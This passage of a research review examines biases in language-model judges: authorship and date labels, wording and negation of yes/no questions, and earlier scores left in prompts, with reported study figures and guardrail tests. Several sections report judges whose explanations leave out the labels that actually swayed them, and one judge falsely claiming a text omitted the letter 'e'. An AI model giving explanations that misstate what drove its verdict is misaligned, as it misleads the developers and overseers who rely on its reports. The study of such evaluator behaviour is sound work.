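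*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested whether authorship labels change how models judge literary style. It paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles, and asked 13 models which passage better matched the style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. GPT-4's passages therefore lost about 20 points when labelled "AI-generated" and gained about 15 when labelled "human-written". People showed the same bias, but the gap between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 for the models. The models showed a similar bias with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the main cause.

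The correction condition in *Faithful or Fabricated?* has a similar problem to the swapped labels. After the researchers corrected the labels, direct-verdict judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts, criteria-first judges 76 to 82%, and evidence-first judges 5 to 22%. The paper takes the high rates as a sign that the judges were following the labels. But with the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr had chosen candidate 1 every time under the swapped labels, and the correction moved the "LLM" label onto candidate 1. A judge that favoured "LLM" should have kept its verdicts, yet these two changed 76% and 82% of theirs.

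The judges may have been reacting to being corrected rather than to the content of the correction. Small models often revise an answer when someone questions it, and none of the five conditions repeats the question with the labels unchanged. The rates show that evidence-first verdicts are more stable when the judge is asked again, which is useful, but without that comparison they don't show how much of the instability came from the labels.

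The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 1,000 pairs per condition, the sampling error on a percentage is at most about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the large differences between prompts, though it could easily explain the differences of a few verdicts among the evidence-first conditions. A larger uncertainty is whether results from five small models of one generation apply to judges in general.

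### Is quoting evidence what helped?

Unlike the other prompts, the evidence-first prompt calls the judge "impartial" instead of "careful", demands quotations, delays the verdict and replaces an overall choice with a sum of scores. The sum alone could produce many ties, because two good paraphrases will often receive the same scores from 0 to 5 on four criteria, whether or not the judge quotes anything. The researchers did not test a version with scores but no quotations, which would show how much the quotations add.

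They also did not test the simplest guardrail, a sentence telling the judge to ignore the labels. It might have worked as well as the longer procedure or had no effect.

Ties are the right answer on equal pairs, so a prompt that produces more of them looks more accurate in this experiment. Elsewhere it could hide real differences. Suppose that one summary of the library article correctly says the council paid half the cost but omits the children's room, while another covers everything and says the council paid the full £2.4 million. With made-up but plausible scores, the evidence-first procedure could give:

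| | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council paid half, room omitted | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Council paid everything, room included | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The judge identifies the false claim but still rates the summaries as tied, because it treats completeness as making up for the error. A summary judge should not let completeness offset an unsupported claim, since one such claim is enough to make a summary unfaithful. The pairs with extractive summaries could have shown whether evidence-first judges still detect real differences in quality, but the paper does not break those results down by prompt.

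In a final check, the researchers gave both candidates identical text under different labels. The judges declared ties in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases and split the rest almost evenly. The researchers do not report which prompt they used, but direct-verdict judges never declared a tie on the paraphrases. If the check used the direct prompt, labels matter only when the judge can find a difference between the texts to justify a choice. If it used the evidence-first prompt, it adds little to the earlier results.

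The labels might even have the opposite effect on judgements of faithfulness. An extractive system copies its sentences from the source, so it has few opportunities to add an unsupported claim. This makes it reasonable to expect a "TradML" summary to be faithful, even if it reads badly, but a judge would still need to check the text.

A sensible version of the evidence-first prompt for summary labelling would keep the quotations, drop the added-up scores and ask for a separate verdict on each claim. None of the experiments described here tested this version.

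### Labels for authors and dates

*The Silent Judge* used stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had them judge answers and stories instead of summaries. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of everyday questions that people answered on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, the prompt gave one line about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". The researchers swapped the two descriptions and measured how much this changed the share of verdicts for the first text.

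Dates had the largest effect on factual answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but in only 42 when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini by 4.

Author labels formed a rough ranking, with experts ahead of unspecified humans, then language models, then unknown sources. Swapping "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o by 16 points on stories and Gemini by 22. The same swap moved them by only 4 and 6 points on factual answers, which could be chance in a sample of 100. GPT-4o shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown", the one comparison that tested the expert label. (Claims of authority inside an answer, such as an invented citation, belong to a later section.)

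These shifts are net figures. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved toward the newer date and 5 moved away from it, the reported shift would be 30 points even though 40 verdicts had changed. The share of verdicts that depend on a label is therefore at least as large as the shift.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3. It added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six judges. A positive shift favours the label named first, and the last two columns give the share of explanations that mention the label.

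| Label | Shift, factual answers (points) | Shift, stories (points) | Mentioned, factual answers | Mentioned, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 13 to 37 | 9 to 71 | 0–57% | 0–5% |
| Human or language model | 6 to 21 | 7 to 45 | 0–2% | 0–1.5% |
| Educated or uneducated | 14 to 51 | 8 to 74 | 2.5–76% | 1.5–13% |
| Old or young author | 7 to 21 | 7 to 31 | 0–8% | 0% |
| Male or female | −5 to 4 | −6 to 2 | 0% | 0% |
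| Black or white | −3 to 5 | 0 to 8 | 0–46% | 0–4% |

Dates, education, age and human authorship moved every judge in the same direction on both kinds of text. Gender had no consistent effect, and ethnicity had little. Training may have taught these models to disregard demographic labels but not the others, though the experiment doesn't examine the cause.

Some of the labels could be informative in this setting. A science answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an educated author is more likely to know the subject, so a judge that cannot check the facts might reasonably take the label into account. That reason does not apply to a judge of summaries, which can check the summary against the source in its prompt.

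Labels could have less effect when judges have a source to check. Averaged over all the labels and judges, the shifts were somewhat smaller on factual answers than on stories (18 points against 23), which fits the idea that labels matter more when quality is a matter of taste. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of fallacious arguments, also fits this idea. It found that source labels biased people more than they biased models, the reverse of what Haverals and Martin found with literary style. But Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people and model judges trusted the same content more when its label named a human author. None of these experiments had judges decide whether a source supports a claim.

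### Newer judges

Most of these experiments used judges that are no longer current. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested three recent ones: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each judge scored the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10. Popov changed only the filename, for instance from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

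The average effects were small. A filename naming an AI model lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, compared with a filename that named Sergey (Popov's first name) or nobody. It raised Claude's scores by 0.12. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's.

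The labels had larger effects on some documents than the averages showed. Gemini scored "Document_from_Chen" only 0.05 points below "Document_from_Sergey" overall, but it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and Sergey 0.35 points higher on a book extract. Changing the filename on the book extract moved Claude's average score by as much as 0.85 points. A developer who checks only the average could therefore conclude that a label is harmless when it raises some scores and lowers others. For a summary judge with a pass mark, these shifts would matter mainly for borderline summaries.

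The way a label reaches the judge may matter too. Popov put the filenames in the prompt because the service that provided access to the models removed filenames from uploaded files. In a small side test with one document, the word "Claude" in the filename raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Claude opened an uploaded file. One document is too few to establish a rule, but the result is a reason to test a judge in the setup the developer will use.

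Pipelines sometimes ask a model to check a summary that it has just written. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied the effect of stating this in the prompt. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets. Because the models wrote no new text, a judge could not recognise its own style. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own sets once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost every set the same scores.

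The researchers then added the label "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Scores were 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale under the "own" label, and it made no difference who had really chosen the set. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores for "own" and lower scores for "another". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, though less for "own".

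The label had a weaker effect on research proposals. "Own" raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1. Chae and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to tasks with checkable answers, which would include judging faithfulness. In the meantime, the prompt "Check this summary" avoids the authorship cue in "Check your summary".

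Popov suggests scrambling identifying information before judging, although a model may still recognise a writing style or a watermark.

### Explanations that leave the label out

A developer who cannot remove a label may not be able to detect its influence by reading the judge's explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, none of the explanations mentioned a label, in any condition. Yet when GPT-4o compared factual answers, at least 30 of its 100 verdicts depended on which answer carried the newer date. The explanations attributed those verdicts to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

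The prompt partly explains the omission. The judge has to give its chosen answer first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better", so it naturally writes about the response. The prompt includes no question about what else affected the choice. Adding one might produce more mentions of the label, but a mention would not be reliable evidence either.

How often a judge's explanations mention a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects its verdicts. In tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations on factual answers and Qwen3 in 57%, and the date labels shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the shifts were nearly as large, at 31 and 29 points, but Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen did so only 5% of the time. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual answers, although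 swapping the ethnicity labels moved those verdicts by only 3 points.

Models can also adapt their explanations to the label without mentioning it. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin had 14 models compare the same two passages under correct and swapped labels, and collected 5,846 pairs of explanations. The models changed their choice of passage in 32.5% of the pairs. When a model discussed rule-following in both explanations, it used that criterion to favour a different passage after the swap in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for clarity.

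Rule-following ought to be harder to reinterpret than style. One exercise in the first experiment was a lipogram, a text written without a particular letter, here "e". Queneau's English translator avoided the letter throughout, while GPT-4's version contained nine "e"s. Judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when its label was correct and in 23 of 36 when the label said that a human had written it. One judge justified the choice by saying, as if after checking, that the text succeeded in "effectively omitting the letter 'e'", which was false. The numbers are small, but this is the closest case here to a faithfulness error, because anyone can check the claim against the text.

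*Faithful or Fabricated?* also tries to measure how much explanations change when the verdict stays the same. It scores the difference between explanations from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite) and reports averages of about 0.75 to 0.81. These averages are hard to believe, because unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that formula. Explanations of the same verdict on the same two summaries would then be closer to opposites than to unrelated texts. The choice of measure matters less in Haverals and Martin's work, because they looked at which passage each argument supported.

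Suppose a developer adds the guardrail "Ignore who wrote the summary" to a prompt, and the judge's explanations never mention the author. This is no evidence that the guardrail worked. It may only have kept the author out of the explanations, or the judge may never have mentioned authors in the first place. GPT-4o's explanations left out the labels even without a guardrail.

Accurate quotations don't show that a judge is ignoring the author's name either. It can quote the library article's line about March correctly and still read it more strictly under one name than under another. To find out, the developer has to change the name and rerun the judge with the guardrail in place.

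## Questions worded toward one answer

A judge's prompt has to include a question, and the question may mention only one possible verdict, as "Is this summary faithful?" and "Does this summary contain an error?" both do. A judge that tends to agree with whatever the question mentions will pass more summaries with the first wording than with the second. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* by asking judges the same thing in a positive and a negative form.

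### Opposite questions about the same text

A judge contradicts itself if it gives the same answer to "Is it toxic?" and "Is it non-toxic?" about the same text. The researchers put the two questions in separate prompts and used four tasks. The last column is the average share of contradictory pairs across 14 judges.

| Task | Items | Positive form | Negative form | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
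| Answers to factual questions | 1,000 | truthful? | not truthful? | 25% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 300 | provided concrete guidance? | avoided concrete guidance? | 25% |
| Online comments | 1,000 | toxic? | non-toxic? | 18% |
| Single sentences | 1,000 | grammatically correct? | grammatically incorrect? | 17% |

None of the tasks compares a text with a source document.

Let *p*₁₁ be the share of pairs where the judge answers "yes" twice and *p*₀₀ the share where it answers "no" twice. Then

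inconsistency = *p*₁₁ + *p*₀₀.

The researchers also measure each judge's lean, which is its overall share of "yes" answers minus one half. With their definitions this works out to

lean = (*p*₁₁ − *p*₀₀) / 2,

so double "yes" and double "no" answers cancel. A judge can have no lean and still contradict itself constantly.

When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, exactly one of its two answers is wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on 6% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 3% of the time, averaged over the two wordings. Its error rate could be much higher, because it can also be wrong both times without contradicting itself.

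### Which judges agree and which reject

Every judge contradicted itself on some pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, at 5.7%, followed by GPT-5 at 5.8%. Eight of the 14 judges stayed below 8.3%. The averages in the table are higher because some small models had very high rates, including Llama 3.2 1B (66%) and Qwen 2.5 3B (60%), which were both worse than the 50% that answering at random would give on average.

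Random variation explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues gave it the same prompts three times, its verdicts differed on only 0.8% of items.

The four Llama models leaned toward "yes" by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and the four OpenAI models leaned toward "no" by 0.6 to 1.4. The Qwen models ranged from 2.2 points toward "yes" to 18.2 points toward "no", the latter for Qwen 2.5 3B. The other leans were small, but the models clearly differed in how they contradicted themselves. The published figures imply that Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" twice on about 7% of pairs and "no" twice on about 2%. For GPT-5, the shares were about 1% and 4%.

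Judges leaned about 3 points toward "yes" on the grammar and toxicity tasks and about 3 points toward "no" on the other two. The reason is unclear because each task also used a different kind of negation. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity pairs but only 4% of the grammar pairs, so the word "non-toxic" may have caused the contradictions, rather than the subject of toxicity.

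The researchers did not test a remedy. Every prompt asked the judge to think step by step and give a reason before its answer, and the contradictions still occurred. The researchers did not run a version without that instruction for comparison. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Leaning toward an answer or misreading "not"

A judge that overlooks the word "not" also gives the same answer twice, "yes" for a truthful answer and "no" for an untruthful one. With equal numbers of each, its lean would be zero. This could partly explain why Llama 3.2 1B had the most contradictions and almost no lean, although opposite leans on different tasks could also have cancelled out.

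Newer models still have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it originally. Some of the negated questions are odd enough that a model might take the "not" for a typing error, and none of these results involve yes/no verdicts. Still, they suggest that contradictory answers to a question and its negation are weak evidence that a model leans toward either answer.

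Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, found the same difficulty when models judged lists of answers. They asked models which answers were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. On one arithmetic problem, GPT-4 picked C as the correct answer and then listed C, D and E as the incorrect ones. Their inconsistency score runs from 0, when the two replies imply the same set of correct answers, to 100, when the two sets share no answers. GPT-4 averaged 40 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 80. Models with higher scores also tended to make more mistakes on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67, though with only six models).

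They tested two remedies on GPT-4 with a set of mathematics problems. One showed the model the reasoning behind each candidate answer. The other added a sentence reminding it that "incorrect options" are the options different from the correct ones. Both reduced the inconsistency. The reminder is a kind of guardrail instruction, but it clarifies the question and doesn't mention bias. A developer whose judge misreads "not" would probably benefit more from it than from the usual instruction not to presume an error.

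Another way to study the effect is to compare a yes/no question with one that names both options. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with legal texts, asking for example "What kind of clause is this?" with "Valid" and "Void" as the choices. GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of about 3,400 English items. The share fell to 37% when the question was "Is this clause valid?" When asked whether it disagreed that the clause was valid, GPT-4o gave answers that amounted to "valid" 43% of the time.

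Braun concludes that models lean toward the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts for the "disagree" question don't support this. "No" means "valid" there, so it should be compared with the "valid" answers to the neutral question, but Braun compares it with the "void" answers. Compared with the neutral "valid" answers, "no" was less common in all five models. The counts fit better with a tendency to reject the claim in the question, although a model that misread "disagree" as "agree" would produce some of the same pattern. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but in no consistent direction.

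### Rewording a question without reversing it

Opposite questions also differ in wording, so some contradictions might have appeared even if both questions had pointed the same way. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of rewording alone. Their benchmark, rebuilt since its first release in April 2026, now has 880 items and 25 judges. Each item comes with two instructions that ask for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

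To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the researchers also gave each judge the same instruction twice. Their measure is

ΔJSS = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, agreed with itself on 99.6% of the factual statements when the prompt was identical and on 89.6% when the wording changed. Rewording therefore cost it 10 points of agreement. Averaged over the judges with stable enough repeat runs, the cost was:

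- 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5;
- 5.7 points for deciding whether a statement is factually correct;
- 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses;
- 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

The researchers had set 2 points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Only the first two losses clearly exceed that threshold after the researchers allow for models from the same company behaving alike. The coherence task shows the judge summaries without their sources. Much of the loss on this task comes from its five-point scale, which gives a verdict more values it can change to. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. A faithfulness label also has two values, so the lower figures are a better guide to it.

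Subtracting the repeat agreement can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording, because a judge that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts has less agreement left to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 20.6 points on coherence through a direct connection, where its repeat agreement was 99.8%, but only 12.4 points inside an agent program, where its repeat agreement was 68.4%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if repeat agreement is below 90%.

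After subtracting random variation, GPT-5-mini's rate of contradiction under opposite questions is about 5 points, no more than the average loss in *JudgeSense* from rewording a factual question without reversing it. The comparison is rough, since *JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models and some of its judges lost less than 2 points on that task. Still, for strong judges, part of the effect that Hwang and colleagues attribute to positive and negative framing could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. They could have measured that part by adding a third question that reworded the first without reversing it.

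### Reversed questions and unrecoded answers

The first version of *JudgeSense* made an easily repeated mistake in wording its factuality instructions. One asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was correct. A judge that correctly assessed an accurate response would therefore answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the others, and the benchmark counted this as a disagreement.

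The remedy is to convert each answer to "accurate" or "inaccurate" before comparing them. The current benchmark has five factuality instructions, which form ten pairs. If one instruction were reversed and its answers were not converted, the four pairs that include it would appear to disagree, and a perfectly consistent judge would seem to agree with itself only 60% of the time.

The researchers recognised the problem because the apparent disagreement was nearly the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the benchmark. They have withdrawn the old figures. The current version has no reversed questions, so it gives no results before and after recoding, and the mistake does not affect its 5.7-point loss for factual statements. However, that figure does not measure how judges handle questions that really are reversed.

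The prompt for judging summaries in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) could cause a similar mix-up. The judge has to evaluate whether a summary contains information that deviates from the document, and then record "Faithfulness" as true or false. The prompt later defines faithfulness in the usual way, so "true" presumably means faithful. But a judge that answers the first question literally would write "true" for an unfaithful summary. Asking for the label "faithful" or "unfaithful" would avoid the ambiguity.

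### Asking both questions about a summary

Suppose a developer asks a judge "Is this summary faithful?" about 1,000 summaries and then, in separate prompts, "Does this summary contain an error?"

| Faithful? | Contains an error? | Summaries | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 820 | Faithful both times |
| No | Yes | 80 | Unfaithful both times |
| Yes | Yes | 90 | Contradictory |
| No | No | 10 | Contradictory |

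The judge's two answers contradict each other on 10% of the summaries, and it leans 4 points toward "yes". A developer who asked only the first question would report that 9% of the summaries were unfaithful, while one who asked only the second would report 17%. Averaging the two gives 13%, which removes a lean toward "yes" if it is equally strong under both questions, but the developer can't tell from these answers whether it is.

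But these two questions are not exact opposites. If the library summary included the 1936 date, a careful judge could reasonably answer "no" to both, since the date is right but the source doesn't support it. A better pair is "Does the source support every claim in this summary?" and "Does this summary contain any claim that the source does not support?" Developers should also avoid negative questions that sound like requests for agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound as if the answer should be "yes".

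Asking both questions identifies summaries whose label depends on the wording. Many will probably be borderline, like the one with the claim about March, so it makes sense to send them to a person. The developer should also repeat one of the questions unchanged to see how many contradictions come from random variation. The questions should stay in separate prompts, because a judge that can see its first answer may make the second one match.

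The check cannot detect an error that the judge makes both times. If a reviewer's note leads the judge to expect errors, it may answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Those answers are consistent but biased. A judge that accepts the 1936 date from its own knowledge would also pass the summary under both questions. Negation in the summary could also cause the same error both times. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models wrongly flag true statements more often when they contain negation, including in summarisation. The 900 consistent verdicts in the example could include any of these errors.

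A conflict between the two answers also doesn't show which one to trust. Ahn and Yin tried choosing a final answer by combining the answers to both forms of the question. This could beat a majority vote over repeated answers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it helped weaker models such as Llama 3 little or not at all.

### Is a tendency to say yes confirmation bias?

A judge that answers "yes" to nearly everything will call a summary faithful when asked whether it is faithful, and erroneous when asked whether it contains errors. This is better described as a response habit than as confirmation bias, because the judge has no settled expectation about the summary and may not have weighed the evidence at all.

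A high pass rate can also come from missed mistakes rather than a tendency to answer "yes". In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges of feedback on students' programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this "agreeableness bias", but judges with no such tendency would produce the same rates if they failed to notice the mistakes. Asking whether there is a mistake would help to tell the two explanations apart, since a judge that overlooks a mistake should answer "no".

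Still, some evidence suggests that a question can also create an expectation about the answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models descriptions of legal, financial and medical cases and asked them to choose among four categories. The models were right 55 to 62% of the time when the question was neutral, 67 to 90% when it named the right category, and 28 to 61% when it named a wrong one. A habit of saying "yes" cannot directly explain this, because the models were choosing a category. But they answered without writing out their reasoning, so it is unclear whether the question changed how they read the case or only which option they picked.

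Hwang and colleagues give an example that looks more like confirmation bias, in which GPT-5 found evidence in the same text for whichever answer the question mentioned. GPT-5 was judging a response to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, it answered "yes" and cited the game's missions and weapons. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, on the grounds that the description was generic.

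In the other example, GPT-5 instead answered "no" to both questions about a plan to steal from a charity, calling it too vague in one case and too specific in the other. Double "no" answers were about four times as common as double "yes" answers, so agreement with the question can explain only a minority of GPT-5's contradictions.

A developer can test whether a summary judge has a habit of answering "yes" by keeping the question and changing the answer words, for instance from "yes" and "no" to "supported" and "unsupported". If the verdicts still move toward whatever the question mentions, the judge is probably responding to the suggestion in the question, and naming both verdicts in the question would be a better fix than changing the answer format.

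## Earlier scores and labels left in the prompt

When a pipeline rejects a summary, it often has a model rewrite it and a judge score the new version. If the record of the first attempt is still in the prompt, the judge sees the old score before giving its own. Suppose the first summary of the library article scored 2 out of 5 for saying that the council had paid the full £2.4 million, and the rewrite corrects this. If the judge gives the rewrite a lower score because of the earlier 2, it is penalising an error that is no longer there.

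Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026) measured how much earlier scores and labels left in the prompt affect a judge and whether a warning to disregard them helps.

### Three versions of one prompt

The researchers set 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. For each task GPT-5.2 wrote one answer, which the researchers wanted to be "competent but not exceptional", and the text never changed after that. The judges scored it from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

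- no metadata, so that the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring rubric;
- a notice that the answer was a revision;
- the revision notice together with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score below 3.99.

The uncued run is the condition without metadata. The researchers drew the prior scores at random, so the scores held no information about the text, but the prompt presented them as genuine. The researchers kept the scores below the pass mark because a real pipeline would not send an accepted answer back for revision.

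The eight judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

The large number of calls gives a precise average for each text, but there are only 20 texts, and only five are summaries. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling tasks rather than calls. The summary scores also cover more than faithfulness, because their rubric comes from SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

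### Lower scores from most judges

In the table, the shift is the average score with the full metadata (revision notice, attempt number and prior score) minus the average without any metadata. The last column gives the change in the share of scores that reached 4.0.

| Judge | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
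| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

The whole interval lies below zero for seven of the eight judges, although two of those effects are tiny. The rise in Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate could be due to chance. Larger models were not reliably less affected, since the pass rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama barely changed, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude, both commercial models, changed most.

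Averaged over all eight judges, factual answers lost 0.338 points, summaries 0.322, creative writing 0.282 and code reviews only 0.047. Factual answers lost more than creative writing even though a judge can check a factual answer more easily than a story.

A shift of a third of a point changes the pass rate more when more texts score near the pass mark. Qwen's scores shifted slightly less than DeepSeek's, but its pass rate fell twice as far, presumably because more of its uncued scores were just above 4.0.

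The texts were fairly good, so their scores had more room to fall than to rise. To see whether this explained the result, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task whose uncued average score was from 3.0 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average shift over all 60 was −0.227 (95% interval −0.343 to −0.098). The limited room to rise therefore can't explain the whole effect.

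### How much of this is the number?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the prior score, because the full metadata also adds an attempt number and changes the layout of the block, and either could affect the judgement. A fourth attempt suggests a struggling writer even without a score. Every prior score was also a failing one, so the judges may have reacted to the rejection rather than to the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest testing a matching block that contains an irrelevant number. Testing passing scores would also be informative, since an anchor of 4.8 should raise a mediocre text's score.

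Two closer analyses of GPT-4.1 give mixed evidence on whether it moves its score toward an earlier one. On one creative-writing text, its average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability it assigned to "4" as the first digit of its score rose from 7% to almost 100% when the full metadata appeared, and was practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the model were moving toward the prior score, 1.0 should have lowered its score more than 3.9 did. However, the first digit cannot show whether the decimals moved, since 4.2 and 4.6 both start with "4".

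On one summary, about relativity, GPT-4.1 clearly did show anchoring in the strict sense, with its score rising by 0.267 points for each additional point in the prior score. Together with the published averages, that slope implies a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after a prior score of 3.9. The average without a prior score was 4.245, so a prior score of 3.9 barely lowered the summary's score, while a prior score of 1.0 lowered it by about 0.8 points.

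Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, used a cleaner design that changed only the number of errors stated in the prompt. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages written by learners of English. One prompt gave a count two higher than the actual number of errors, and another gave a count two lower, a difference of four. Between these prompts, the number of errors reported differed by 3.3 to 3.7 for two GPT and two Claude models, but by only about 0.1 to 0.2 for two Gemini models.

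A number in the prompt can therefore change a verdict on its own, at least in some model families. But Yang's prompts stated the error count as a fact ("exactly" so many errors), so the models may just have been following the prompt. An earlier score is weaker evidence about the new text than a stated error count.

One of Yang's passages had four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them unaided. When told there were six, it listed the same one again and added five that did not exist. Four of those five were supposed spaces before punctuation marks. A summary judge given the sentence "the previous version had six unsupported claims" might similarly flag fair paraphrases, such as "opens in March", to reach six.

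### Telling the judge to disregard the metadata

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt, using GPT-4.1 and the relativity summary at temperature 0. The first was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, ending with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The second was an instruction to reason step by step and assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score.

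They ran each prompt 100 times without metadata and 400 times with it, 100 for each prior score (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9). The shifts below come from unrounded averages.

| Prompt | No metadata | With prior score | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | −0.462 to −0.395 |
| With warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.479 to −0.435 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | −0.703 to −0.565 |

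The warning did not reduce the shift, and there is little evidence that it increased it, since the intervals for the first two rows overlap. Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift by almost half, even though *Faithful or Fabricated?* found that asking for evidence first kept verdicts steady under authorship labels. All the intervals reflect variation between calls on this one summary, so they don't indicate what would happen on another.

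A developer who looked only at the runs with a prior score could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion about the warning. In those runs, adding the warning raises the average from 3.817 to 4.043, which takes it over the pass mark, so the old score no longer seems to lower the judge's rating of the summary.

Adding a run with no cue and no warning would not have corrected the mistake. The three-run test described earlier (no cue, cue, cue plus warning) would give 4.245, 3.817 and 4.043, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed just over half of a 0.43-point bias. But the warning also raised the score from 4.245 to 4.500 when there was no metadata to disregard, so its whole apparent benefit comes from making the judge give higher scores in general.

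So the test needs a fourth run, with the guardrail but without the cue. The guardrail's effect on the bias is then

(cued − uncued, with guardrail) − (cued − uncued, without guardrail),

which here is −0.457 − (−0.429) = −0.028, or slightly more bias than before. A positive result would have meant that the warning helped.

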